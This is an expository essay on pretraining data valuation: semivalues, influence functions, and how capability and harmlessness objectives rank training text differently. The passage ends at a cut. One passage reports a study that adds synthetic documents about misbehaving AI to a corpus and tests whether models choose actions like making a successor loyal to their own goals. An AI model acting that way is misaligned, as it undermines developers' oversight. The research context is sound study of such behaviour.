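# Whose objective defines the value of pretraining data: capability measures against alignment measures

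## What it means to give pretraining data a value

Pretraining data is the text from which a large language model first learns. Most of it comes from web pages, and developers add code, scientific papers and reference works. Data valuation is the attempt to estimate how much a piece of that text, such as a document, a website or a whole category, contributes to the finished model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes researchers' proposals to use these estimates to pay contributors, decide what data to buy and filter out poor examples. Developers make the same kind of judgement, usually more crudely, whenever they decide what to train on.

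The value of pretraining data always depends on how the resulting model is measured. Text from a chemistry forum may raise a model's score on a science exam but also supply knowledge that its developer would prefer it to lack. Ranking text by the skill it produces may therefore give a different order from ranking it by the conduct or safety it produces.

### From raw text to assistant

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts each next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code along with the model. The pretraining stage used about 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed,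 with 100 billion tokens of more selected text, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a further 50 to 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long documents. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another model, describes midtraining as a bridge, because it moves the training data closer in subject, format and length to what the model will process later.

These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces the successful attempts. Building the base model takes most of the compute, over 90% of the total for Olmo 3.

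Every token takes about the same amount of compute to process, whatever its value, and the web holds far more tokens than a training run has the compute to process. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult content, non-English text and malformed pages, which left 38.8 billion documents, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. About 3.2 billion of those contributed to the final training mix, or roughly one in eighty of the original documents.

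Developers also repeat text they like, which scarce compute alone does not explain. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and a training run of 23.8 trillion. The model was trained on its code 2.3 times on average, but on the web text in languages other than English only 0.7 times. Reflection AI repeated code while leaving other text unused, which only makes sense if the code was worth more to the developer.

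### Value as a counterfactual

To say that a document helped is to say that the model would have been worse without it. The standard definition makes this comparison explicit. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, write it as

u(S) = perf(A(S))

Here S is a set of training data, A is the training procedure that turns the data into a model, perf is a metric that scores the model, and u is the utility. By convention higher is better, so a loss (a measure of prediction error) takes a minus sign. For example, *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) defines utility in pretraining as minus the loss on some target text.

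The simplest data value that follows is the leave-one-out value. For a document z in a corpus D,

v(z) = u(D) − u(D without z)

If a model scores 62% on an exam when z is in the corpus and 60% when it is not, z is worth two percentage points of exam accuracy. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls this kind of retraining "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach". (Its formula subtracts losses, so helpful data gets a negative value there. With u as written above, a positive value always means that the data helped.) Leave-one-out is the simplest of the semivalues, which average a document's contribution over subsets of the corpus.

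At the scale of a language model, nobody can compute this for single documents, because each value needs its own training run and Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 processors for nearly four weeks. Even with unlimited money, the effect of one document would be too small to distinguish from noise. Diehl and Wilson point out that the comparison only makes sense if retraining is stable, and in practice two runs on identical data differ a little because of random choices made during training. Reflection AI tests each proposed change to its data on a series of small models of increasing size. It calculates how much compute the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, then divides that by the compute the new recipe used. The company found that differences under 5% in this ratio could be due to chance. The effect of changing the whole mixture can fall within that margin, so the effect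 of one web page among billions certainly would.

Redundancy causes a different problem. If fifty websites carry the same proof, removing one copy changes nothing, so every copy has a leave-one-out value near zero, even though removing all fifty might make the model worse. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) notes that many items can appear to have negligible value under this method. Min and colleagues conclude more generally that values do not simply add up, because duplicates overlap and dissimilar documents can complement each other. They trained 50-million-parameter models on many different subsets of a corpus and checked how well various methods predicted which subsets would do best. They scored each method by rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The best method that added up individual scores averaged 0.174. A method with a term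 for overlap between documents reached 0.361, which is still far from reliable.

For these reasons, experimenters usually value groups of data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) removes one data source at a time and retrains a small stand-in model. A negative result marks the source as harmful or redundant "under this value function", but another function could give the same source a positive value.

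The value of pretraining data also depends on which change to the data is being considered. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture. These are different counterfactuals, so an estimate of one does not support conclusions about another. A text's value also changes during training. It depends on what the model has already learned, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains, so a text that helped to build an ability early on may add little later.

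### Filters, mixtures and influence scores

Developers rarely write down v(z). They do, however, make decisions that amount to valuations, and each of these has a utility inside it.

A filter selects data document by document. The quality classifier for Olmo 3 is a small program trained to distinguish chosen "good" examples, including chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from an online forum, from ordinary web text. It scores every page by how closely it resembles the good examples. In one illustration from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The score doesn't depend on any benchmark, but the choice of examples reflects a view of what the model should be good at. A toxicity filter works in the same way. It removes documents that a classifier or word list marks as insulting, obscene or threatening, and the implied measure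 of value is how the model behaves.

A filter can also remove data that is useful for its intended purpose. Reflection AI applied a widely used set of web-cleaning rules to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages in its final corpus, which it had judged worth training on, and found that the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens.

Mixture weights are coarser and set the share of training that goes to each domain, such as code or encyclopedias. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the best mixture as the one that minimises the trained model's loss on held-out text, which makes the utility explicit. Olmo 3's developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predicted performance on each benchmark task from the weights, and then solved for the mixture with the best predicted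 average. That mixture was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When they changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced different mixtures from the same pool of text.

Influence functions use gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They can score individual documents or even tokens, but they also need a target, and the choice of target determines the utility.

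### Skill, and three kinds of safety

A capability utility measures skill. A typical one in data selection is bits per byte, which the Olmo 3 developers minimised. It measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer to a test question, adjusted for the answer's length. Small models often do no better than chance at picking an answer, but this finer measure can still show progress.

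Alignment utilities measure a model's behavior or safety, and researchers have used several kinds. One measures how little toxic text the model produces, often with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The model continues the openings, and a classifier scores the continuations for toxicity.

Another objective is ignorance of hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measures this with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice biology exam used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A lower score is better, so the utility is minus the accuracy.

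A third utility is the share of test questions on which the model picks the acceptable action. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the system's own goals. This measures which action a model selects in a written question, and may not predict what the same model does with real tools and real consequences.

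Toxicity scores and scenario choices measure a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with the abilities it has. Ignorance is the lack of an ability, and a model can be ignorant without being inclined to refuse. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the relevant biology lacked the knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. Other models know the material but have learned to refuse.

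Ignorance is a special case in any comparison with capability, because it is a capability utility with the sign reversed. If the skill benchmark and the hazard exam contained identical questions, every document that gained value under one measure would lose the same amount under the other. In practice the questions overlap only partly, so how severe the conflict appears will depend a good deal on how much virology the skill benchmark contains. Toxicity and scenario choices are not opposed to skill by definition, and only experiments can show how they relate to it.

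### What it means for two rankings to diverge

The claim that two utilities rank data differently can mean several things, and people can easily shift from a weak version to a strong one without noticing.

The weakest form of disagreement between two measures is low rank correlation across the whole corpus, which is not hard to produce. Tamine and colleagues valued the rows of small tabular datasets by a classifier's accuracy and by its F1 score, another standard measure. With Shapley values, a well-known semivalue, the rank correlation between the two valuations was 0.95 on one dataset and −0.47 on another. These tables had a hundred training rows and were not web corpora, but they show that two standard measures of the same task can rank the same data in nearly unrelated or even opposed ways.

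A more practical meaning is that the two utilities lead a developer to keep different documents. A developer who discards most of the web may not care how the discarded documents are ranked. The number of documents kept under both rankings is what matters, and it depends on where the developer sets the cutoff.

Two utilities disagree in the strongest sense when the same document improves the model on one and worsens it on the other, and only this is a true conflict. Suppose four documents have capability values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and harmlessness values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is −1, and a developer with room for two documents would choose a different pair under each utility. Yet all four documents improve the model in both respects, so a budget large enough to include them all would end the disagreement. If the harmlessness values were instead 2, 1, −1 and −2, the rank correlation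 would be 1, but the last two documents would make the model both more capable and more harmful, and no budget would resolve that. A rank correlation, high or low, therefore cannot show whether capability and harmlessness truly conflict.

Whether a document's value is positive or negative also depends on what replaces it. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, they repeated parts of the remaining corpus to keep the training length constant. A negative value in such an experiment means that the text was worse than its replacement. Without a replacement, the result also reflects the effect of training on less data. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small model, in which dropping the half of the documents with the highest estimated influence on toxicity cut toxic output by 33% but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error,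 by 21%. The dropped documents may have negative value by the toxicity measure and positive value by perplexity, but losing half of any small corpus would probably hurt prediction too.

### Base model or finished assistant

The training procedure A can stop at the base model or continue through post-training, and applying the same test at these two points gives two different utilities. To check that capability gains in the base model lasted, Olmo 3 instruction-tuned models trained on candidate midtraining mixes and tested them again.

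Whether pretraining data improves or worsens a model's conduct can depend on whether the conduct is measured before or after post-training. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to an ordinary corpus, making up about 1% of the training text. The base model's rate of bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents, but did not change on a separate set of questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the model trained without them. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A company that offers only a finished assistant can reasonably judge the data by conduct after post-training. One that also publishes its base model has to consider both measurements,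 since other people will build on the base model with their own post-training or none.

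## What the mathematics says when the objective changes

Under leave-one-out or any other semivalue, a document's values for capability and for harmlessness determine its value for any weighted mix of the two. A developer can therefore calculate exactly when a shift in priorities would reverse the ranking of two documents.

### Averaging over many possible corpora

Take a corpus of n documents and pick one of them, z. For any set S of the other documents, the marginal contribution of z is

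u(S with z) − u(S)

Let Δₖ(z) stand for the average of this difference over every set S of exactly k documents. It measures how much z helps a model that has learned from k others. A semivalue combines these averages, one for each possible size of S:

φ(z) = ω₀Δ₀(z) + ω₁Δ₁(z) + … + ωₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁(z)

The weights ω are never negative and add up to 1. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the last term, where S is everything except z. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same weight, 1/n, while the Banzhaf value gives each subset the same weight. A corpus has far more medium-sized subsets than very small or very large ones, so the Banzhaf value mostly reflects what a document adds to a subset containing about half of the corpus.

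Lloyd Shapley devised his value in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. It is the only semivalue for which the values of all n documents always add up to u(D) − u(∅), the gain of the fully trained model over an untrained one. This makes it attractive for paying contributors. Computing the values exactly requires a separate training run for every subset of the corpus, and just thirty documents have more than a billion subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of subsets.

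### Mixing capability with harmlessness

Suppose a developer's utility U is a weighted mix of a capability utility C and a harmlessness utility H, with w between 0 and 1:

U = wC + (1 − w)H

Adding z to a set S then changes U by

w[C(S with z) − C(S)] + (1 − w)[H(S with z) − H(S)]

A semivalue only averages and adds such differences, which leaves the factors w and 1 − w as they were. The value of z under the mix is therefore

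φ_U(z) = w φ_C(z) + (1 − w) φ_H(z)

When an objective is a weighted average of two others, a document's value under it is the same weighted average of its values under those two. Game theorists call this property linearity and treat it as one of the axioms that define semivalues. For example, a document worth 4 for capability and −2 for harmlessness is worth 1 when the objective is the plain average of the two.

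The derivation doesn't require z to be a single document, so it also works for a website or a whole category of text. It works for a single ablation too. A developer who trains one model with forum text and one without, and tests both for skill and toxicity, can calculate the value of the forum text for every w. Both tests have to use the same models, either before post-training or after it.

The formula only covers objectives that are weighted sums. A developer may instead want the most capable model whose toxicity stays below a fixed limit, and no single w chosen in advance expresses that objective.

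### Five documents and two objectives

The following values are invented. The column for w = 1 gives each document's capability value, the column for w = 0 gives its harmlessness value, and the columns between them give mixes of the two.

| Document | w = 1 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, textbook | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| B, forum quarrel | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| C, moderation guide | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
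| D, spam | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| E, violent novel | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

The order of the five documents is A, E, B, C, D by capability and C, A, D, E, B by harmlessness. Kendall's rank correlation is a common way to compare two rankings. It takes the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Five documents make ten pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on five, so the correlation is 0.

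Each pair on which the rankings disagree changes places exactly once as w rises from 0 to 1. The novel overtakes the spam at 1/6, the textbook overtakes the moderation guide at 3/7, the quarrel overtakes the spam at 1/2, the novel overtakes the guide at 5/8, and the quarrel overtakes the guide at 7/8. Only the change at 5/8 affects a developer with room for two documents, who would choose the textbook and the guide below that weight and the textbook and the novel above it. Although the two rankings are uncorrelated, a developer with room for three would choose the textbook, the guide and the novel at every weight between 1/6 and 7/8.

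Two objectives can also rank a whole corpus in nearly the same order and still keep different text. Suppose a thousand documents are ranked by capability, and the harmlessness ranking is identical except that the top hundred swap places as a block with the next hundred. Only 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs change order, so the correlation is still 0.96. But a developer who keeps the best hundred documents would choose a completely different hundred under each objective.

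The threshold of 0.625 also depends on the units. If the harmlessness test awarded twice as many points for the same behaviour, the novel would overtake the guide at about 0.77. "We weight capability and safety equally" therefore has no definite meaning until the developer says how each is scored.

### Documents as points, objectives as directions

Tamine and colleagues represent linearity geometrically. They plot each document as a point, with its value under one utility as the horizontal coordinate and its value under the other as the vertical coordinate. They call the resulting cloud of points the dataset's spatial signature. An arrow from the origin represents a mixed utility. With capability on the horizontal axis, the arrow points right for w = 1, up for w = 0, and in between for intermediate values of w.

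Each document's rank depends on how far along the arrow's line a perpendicular from its point lands. At w = 0.625 the arrow is at right angles to the line joining the novel and the guide, so both perpendiculars land on the same spot and the two documents tie. If the arrow turns slightly towards capability, the novel ranks above the guide.

If one document is better than another for both capability and harmlessness, it ranks higher at every w, so two documents can trade places only if each is better on one of the measures. When all the points in the picture lie close to a rising line, hardly any pair can trade places, and the choice of w barely matters.

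Tamine and colleagues derive a measure of robustness from this picture. They start from a random direction, turn the arrow whichever way is quicker until p pairs have swapped, and record the angle. They average this angle over all starting directions and divide by 45 degrees, the largest average possible. A result near 1 means the ranking usually survives a large change of utility, and a result near 0 means a small turn reorders many pairs.

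This measure has a serious weakness for capability and harmlessness. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the points lie on one straight line through the origin, even a falling line. The points lie on a falling line if the hazard exam and the skill benchmark contain identical questions, so the robustness score is 1 even though the entire ranking flips at w = 0.5. The average also covers directions that no developer would choose, such as those that reward toxicity. It would be more useful to count the swaps between w = 0 and w = 1, which is the number of disagreeing pairs that Kendall's correlation already uses.

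### How far real rankings move

The earlier figures for accuracy and F1 come from a larger experiment, in which Tamine and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 100 rows from each of eight public datasets. They used the same trained models and sampled subsets for every metric, so that only the metric differed. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the classifier flags. They also tested negative log loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

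The table gives Kendall correlations between the data values under two metrics, followed by the robustness measure for 500 swaps. With 100 rows there are 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower the correlation by about 0.2.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss, Shapley | Robustness, Shapley | Robustness, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
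| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

On the credit data, turning the objective by just under four degrees was enough on average to swap the order of 500 pairs of Shapley values, compared with about 37 degrees for Banzhaf values.

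The log loss column is the most relevant to pretraining, where loss and benchmark accuracy are both used as capability utilities. On the breast cancer data, accuracy and F1 give almost the same ranking, while accuracy and log loss give largely opposite ones. If two capability measures can disagree this much, a low correlation between a capability measure and a toxicity measure is weak evidence of a special conflict between capability and safety. An experiment on that conflict needs to use the agreement between two capability measures on the same data as a baseline.

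Tamine and colleagues also report that, with Shapley values, accuracy and F1 shared about 18% of their ten highest-valued rows on the credit data and 78% on the wind data. These figures are rough at best, because some do not fit the correlations. For the breast cancer data, they report that fewer than half of the top 50 rows match, which means more than 25 were replaced. But replacing L rows in a top set reverses the order of at least L² pairs, so, barring ties, a correlation of 0.95 among 100 rows allows at most 11 replacements.

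The Banzhaf value was more stable in most of these tests. On the Titanic data, the two metrics agreed most closely about a row's contribution to medium-sized training sets, which is where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. That stability is a poor reason to prefer it for pretraining, though. A developer deciding whether to add a source to a nearly complete corpus wants to know its effect on that corpus, and the Banzhaf value mostly reflects the source's effect on corpora about half that size.

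### Choosing the utility to favour certain data

Diehl and Wilson draw a harsher conclusion from this sensitivity. They argue that semivalues are arbitrary, because a valuator could defend many utilities, and gameable, because a dishonest valuator can pick whichever one favours certain data. They tested three choices a valuator has to make, using five small datasets in total.

Defining the objective includes choosing how to score tiny training sets. A model trained on three rows may be meaningless, so a valuator can reasonably treat every set below some size as if it produced an untrained model. Another choice is the scale of the score. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they can give different data values. The last choice is the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the benefit of a true positive, which Diehl and Wilson varied from 1 to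 1.5.

On a credit dataset, changing only how tiny training sets were treated could shift the median row's Shapley value by about five times the average value. Across the datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of rows could either pass or fail a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10%, depending on the utility. That is sizeable compared with the share removed.

Changing the scale of the scores can reverse the Shapley ranking of two documents, even though it never changes which model is better. Suppose a corpus has three documents, a, b and c. Training on a alone gives a score of 10 and on b alone a score of 5, while a and c together give 20, and b and c together give 24. The Shapley value of a exceeds that of b by half of (10 − 5) plus half of (20 − 24), or 0.5. Squaring every score changes the difference to half of (100 − 25) plus half of (400 − 576), or −50.5, so b now ranks above a. Leave-one-out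 ranks b above a on either scale, since the model scores 24 without a and 20 without b.

These problems affect pretraining to different degrees. The treatment of tiny training sets hardly matters, because developers compare large corpora and leave-one-out never uses small ones. As Diehl and Wilson point out, the scale of a single measure doesn't affect a leave-one-out ranking. But scale does matter when a developer combines two measures. Reporting toxicity as a logarithm instead of a percentage changes how much a given improvement counts relative to a gain in skill, just as a change of units moved the threshold for the violent novel.

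The relative cost of errors carries over most directly, because it plays the same role as w. A seller of the violent novel would argue for a weight above 0.625, and a seller of the moderation guide would argue for a lower one. Diehl and Wilson use linearity to show that a valuator can search a range of cost ratios with little more work than an honest valuation requires. In pretraining, the valuator would train the models once, test them for capability and harmlessness, and use the results to calculate the ranking for every w.

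Such a valuator has limited power, because no weight w puts the spam among the top two documents or removes the textbook from them. An honest developer can do the same calculation and publish the results for the whole range of weights, which would show buyers and sellers which choices depend on w.

### Why the values of single documents do not add up

Linearity lets us add one document's values under several utilities, but it does not imply that the values of several documents add up to the value of the group.

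Duplicates, which leave-one-out undervalues, can also cause problems when a developer selects data by Shapley value. Suppose two pages contain the same proof. Including one or both raises a benchmark score by 10 points, and a third page on another subject adds 4 points regardless of which others are included. The leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4, which add up to the total gain of 14. But a developer who keeps the two pages with the highest Shapley values keeps both copies and gains 10 points, when one copy and the third page would have gained 14.

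The same arithmetic matters for safety. Two copies of the same dangerous instructions each have a leave-one-out value of zero under a utility that rewards ignorance. If instead each page holds half of the instructions and neither half is useful alone, deleting either page reduces knowledge as much as deleting both. Leave-one-out then attributes the full harm to each page, so the two values add up to twice the harm the pair does.

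Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that no formula can recover the value of every subset of documents from Shapley values. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n documents but only n Shapley values, so very different utilities can give every document the same Shapley value, even when their best subsets differ.

They also explain why this causes trouble on real tasks. Test accuracy is an average over many questions, so by linearity a training example's value is the average of its values for each question. That average doesn't show which questions the example helps with, so selecting the examples with the highest averages can produce a set that covers some questions many times over and others not at all. In some of their experiments, this method did worse than random selection.

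Their alternative keeps a separate value for each test question. It adds examples one at a time and gives less weight to helping with questions that the chosen examples already cover. This method did better than choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values in all of their main tests, which ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Ordinary Shapley selection worked better when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, because a wrong label tends to do harm on almost every question. By analogy, single-document values might be good for separating garbage from the rest of the web but much less reliable for choosing among decent pages, such as between a textbook and a violent novel.

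Combining capability and harmlessness into one number per document discards still more information. A developer could have a hundred documents that all reduce the same kind of insult and none that reduce threats, and be unable to tell from the combined values. The weighted-sum formula is still exact when the developer adds or removes a group of documents as a whole, which is another reason to value whole sources by ablation.

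### From small tables to language models

The weighted-sum formula and the geometry hold for a corpus of any size. The effect sizes that Tamine and colleagues and Diehl and Wilson measured may not hold for larger corpora, because a single row can noticeably change the result in tables as small as theirs. The rankings also depend on the model. When Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric but replaced logistic regression with a small neural network, the new Shapley rankings on four datasets had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.82 with the original ones. Developers who value pretraining data with small stand-in models face the same kind of uncertainty.

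Tamine and colleagues also never tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that they use to motivate their work. Their experiments on mixed utilities, including those in the appendices, combine standard measures of prediction, such as squared error with absolute error, or accuracy with recall. No one can infer from their correlations how closely skill and harmlessness agree in web text.

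A later paper, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to language models by valuing nine sources of preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers for post-training. Calculating exact Shapley values would normally require training 511 models, one for each combination of sources, but the paper uses only one model per source. It shows that, under ideal training, each source changes the relative log-probabilities of possible answers by a fixed amount, so the changes from several sources can be added together. Compared with models actually trained on several sources, these sums had errors of at most twice the ordinary variation between repeated training runs.

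Three reward models, which are trained to rate answers, then scored the answers that each combination of sources favoured. The values of the nine sources were broadly similar under all three. This is more encouraging than the results on small tables, but some agreement would be expected because all three models rate general answer quality. None of them measures harmlessness separately, and the data comes from post-training rather than pretraining.

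Shapley values are now feasible to calculate for pretraining data too. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that calculates contributions during a single run, and its most efficient version adds almost no computing time. It therefore values the data for the particular model that the run produces, whereas the usual method averages over many hypothetical models. If a developer applied the single-run method to a skill target and a toxicity target in the same run, each piece of pretraining data would have two coordinates, like the five documents in the invented example.

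## Tracing benchmark skill and toxic output back to training text

An ablation shows what a whole source contributes, but not which of its pages matter. Influence functions estimate the effect of each page from a single trained model. They rely on gradients, which measure how a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters. Researchers have used the same calculation to look for training text that contributes to benchmark skill and to toxic output.

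### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose a developer gives document x slightly more weight in training. The parameters end up in a slightly different place, and any measured output f of the model changes with them. Per unit of added weight, f changes by approximately

influence of x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's prediction loss on x. Its gradient, ∇L(x), is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which explains the minus sign.

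The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss on the whole corpus curves around the trained parameters. In directions where it curves sharply, even a small move would worsen predictions on other documents, so extra weight on x moves the parameters very little. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes this adjustment. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates the shift in the parameters, and ∇f, the gradient of the output, converts that shift into a change in f.

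If f is a utility, dividing the influence by the number of documents in the corpus estimates the leave-one-out value of document x. If f is something unwanted, such as the probability of an insult, a positive influence means the document did harm.

The formula assumes a tiny change to a model whose training has fully converged, but developers stop training language models before that point. H is also too large to compute, with about 26 quadrillion entries for a model with 160 million parameters, so researchers approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent of each other.

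The objective enters the formula only through ∇f. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with loss curvatures of 1 and 4. Document P has the loss gradient (−2, −4) and document Q has (−1, 4). Reversing the signs and dividing by the curvatures gives parameter shifts of (2, 1) for P and (1, −1) for Q. Each document's score is the dot product of its shift with ∇f. If skill has the gradient (3, 1), P scores 7 and Q scores 2. If harmlessness has the gradient (1, −2), P scores 0 and Q scores 3. Changing the objective from skill to harmlessness therefore reverses the ranking of the documents without changing their parameter shifts.

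Two objectives rank every possible document alike only if their gradients, after multiplication by H⁻¹, point in the same direction. If H also describes how gradients vary from document to document, which is roughly true of a model that fits its data well, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the H⁻¹-weighted cosine between the objectives' gradients. In the example, the cosine is 0.14 without the weighting and 0.58 with it, because the objectives conflict on the second parameter, which training moves less easily.

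### Selecting text for benchmark skill

*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) chose pretraining text by its estimated effect on particular benchmarks. It used linear datamodels, which predict a trained model's loss on a test question by adding up a fixed weight for each document in the training set. It estimated these weights from the gradients of four small models, averaged each document's weights over the questions in a benchmark, and kept the documents that lowered the predicted loss most.

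The researchers used a method called DsDm to select training text from 217 million passages in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. For each of four benchmarks, they trained models with 125 million parameters on the selected text and tested them on held-out questions. DsDm improved performance on all four, and the small models matched a model trained with ten times the compute on randomly chosen text.

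Engstrom and colleagues compared DsDm with two common ways of choosing text that resembles the target. One used a classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web text, and the other matched short word sequences. Neither reliably did better than random selection on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, or on a set of computer science problems. The two methods performed as well as DsDm only on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a story passage.

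The most useful text often looked unpromising. For SQuAD, DsDm selected passages such as an advertisement for leather sofas that contained a question, while the similarity methods selected tidy encyclopedic prose. For two other benchmarks, many of the passages DsDm selected looked like nonsense. The passages it rated worst for SQuAD often contained questions and answers too, so a person skimming the corpus would probably have kept them, but training on them gave worse results than training on random text.

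To test general skill, the researchers selected training text using LAMBADA, SQuAD and a trivia benchmark as joint targets, then evaluated the models on 15 benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched one trained on random text with twice the compute. None of the similarity methods beat random selection, even with the same three targets.

Later work suggests that similarity can be more useful than this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents using benchmark examples and reaches the conclusion in its title. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a filter that matches documents to seven target tasks. On those tasks, the filter beat random selection by 3.3 percentage points with one web corpus and 1.8 with another. How researchers measure similarity evidently matters, so Engstrom and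 colleagues' result does not rule out every method based on it.

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, addressed a different weakness of DsDm, which scores the corpus once even though a document's value changes during training. To measure influence without the Hessian, they trained the current model for one step on a single document and recorded how much its loss on LAMBADA fell. Doing this for every document would take too much compute, so they did it for a sample and trained a small language model to predict the result from a document's text. They then used this "data influence model" to score the whole corpus. Every 10,000 training steps, they updated the data influence model and selected a new fifth of the corpus, favouring documents with high scores.

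Across nine benchmarks, this raised average accuracy over random selection from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with a billion. DsDm gained only 0.4 and 0.3 points in the same tests. All of these gains are smaller than the reported standard errors of about 1.4 points, but the larger model matched the accuracy of random selection with 43% of the compute, including the compute used for scoring.

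The scores needed updating because a passage's usefulness could change during training. When Yu and colleagues ranked 80,000 passages by usefulness, a football report from Wikipedia fell from second place after 20,000 training steps to about 23,000th by 30,000 steps. A comparison of skill and harmlessness rankings would therefore need to take both from the same point in training.

### Disagreement among skill benchmarks

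Even changing from one skill benchmark to another can change which text looks valuable. Engstrom and colleagues found that selecting text for LAMBADA alone gave models less world knowledge than selecting at random. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, changing the target tasks replaced 55% of the documents the filter kept. The new selection was 1.7 points worse than random on the original tasks, where the original selection had beaten random. On the new tasks, both selections beat random by similar amounts.

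The format of the questions can affect how many documents count as helpful. Yu and colleagues scored documents by their effect on a set of science questions, posed once as multiple choice and once with the model writing out the answer. More documents helped in the written format, which is closer to what pretraining teaches. The share of helpful documents was more than 20 percentage points higher with LAMBADA as the target than with the other targets.

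*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) comes closest to comparing rankings directly. It scores the same code data by its influence on each of seven programming tasks, then measures the rank correlations between the scores. The scores correlated strongly when the tasks were versions of one test in different programming languages. On less similar tasks, the same data could have very different and even opposite effects.

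These results provide part of the baseline needed for any comparison of skill with harmlessness. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable target, their method could also help align models during pretraining, but they did not test this.

### Removing the documents behind toxic output

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence functions to find the pretraining text responsible for toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. From RealToxicityPrompts they took sentence openings with continuations that a classifier had marked as toxic. Their f was the average log-probability that the model gave to these continuations. They calculated each training document's influence on f, removed the documents with the highest scores, and trained a new model from scratch on what remained. (The paper's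 later equations omit the minus sign from the influence formula, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, they would put the documents in reverse order.)

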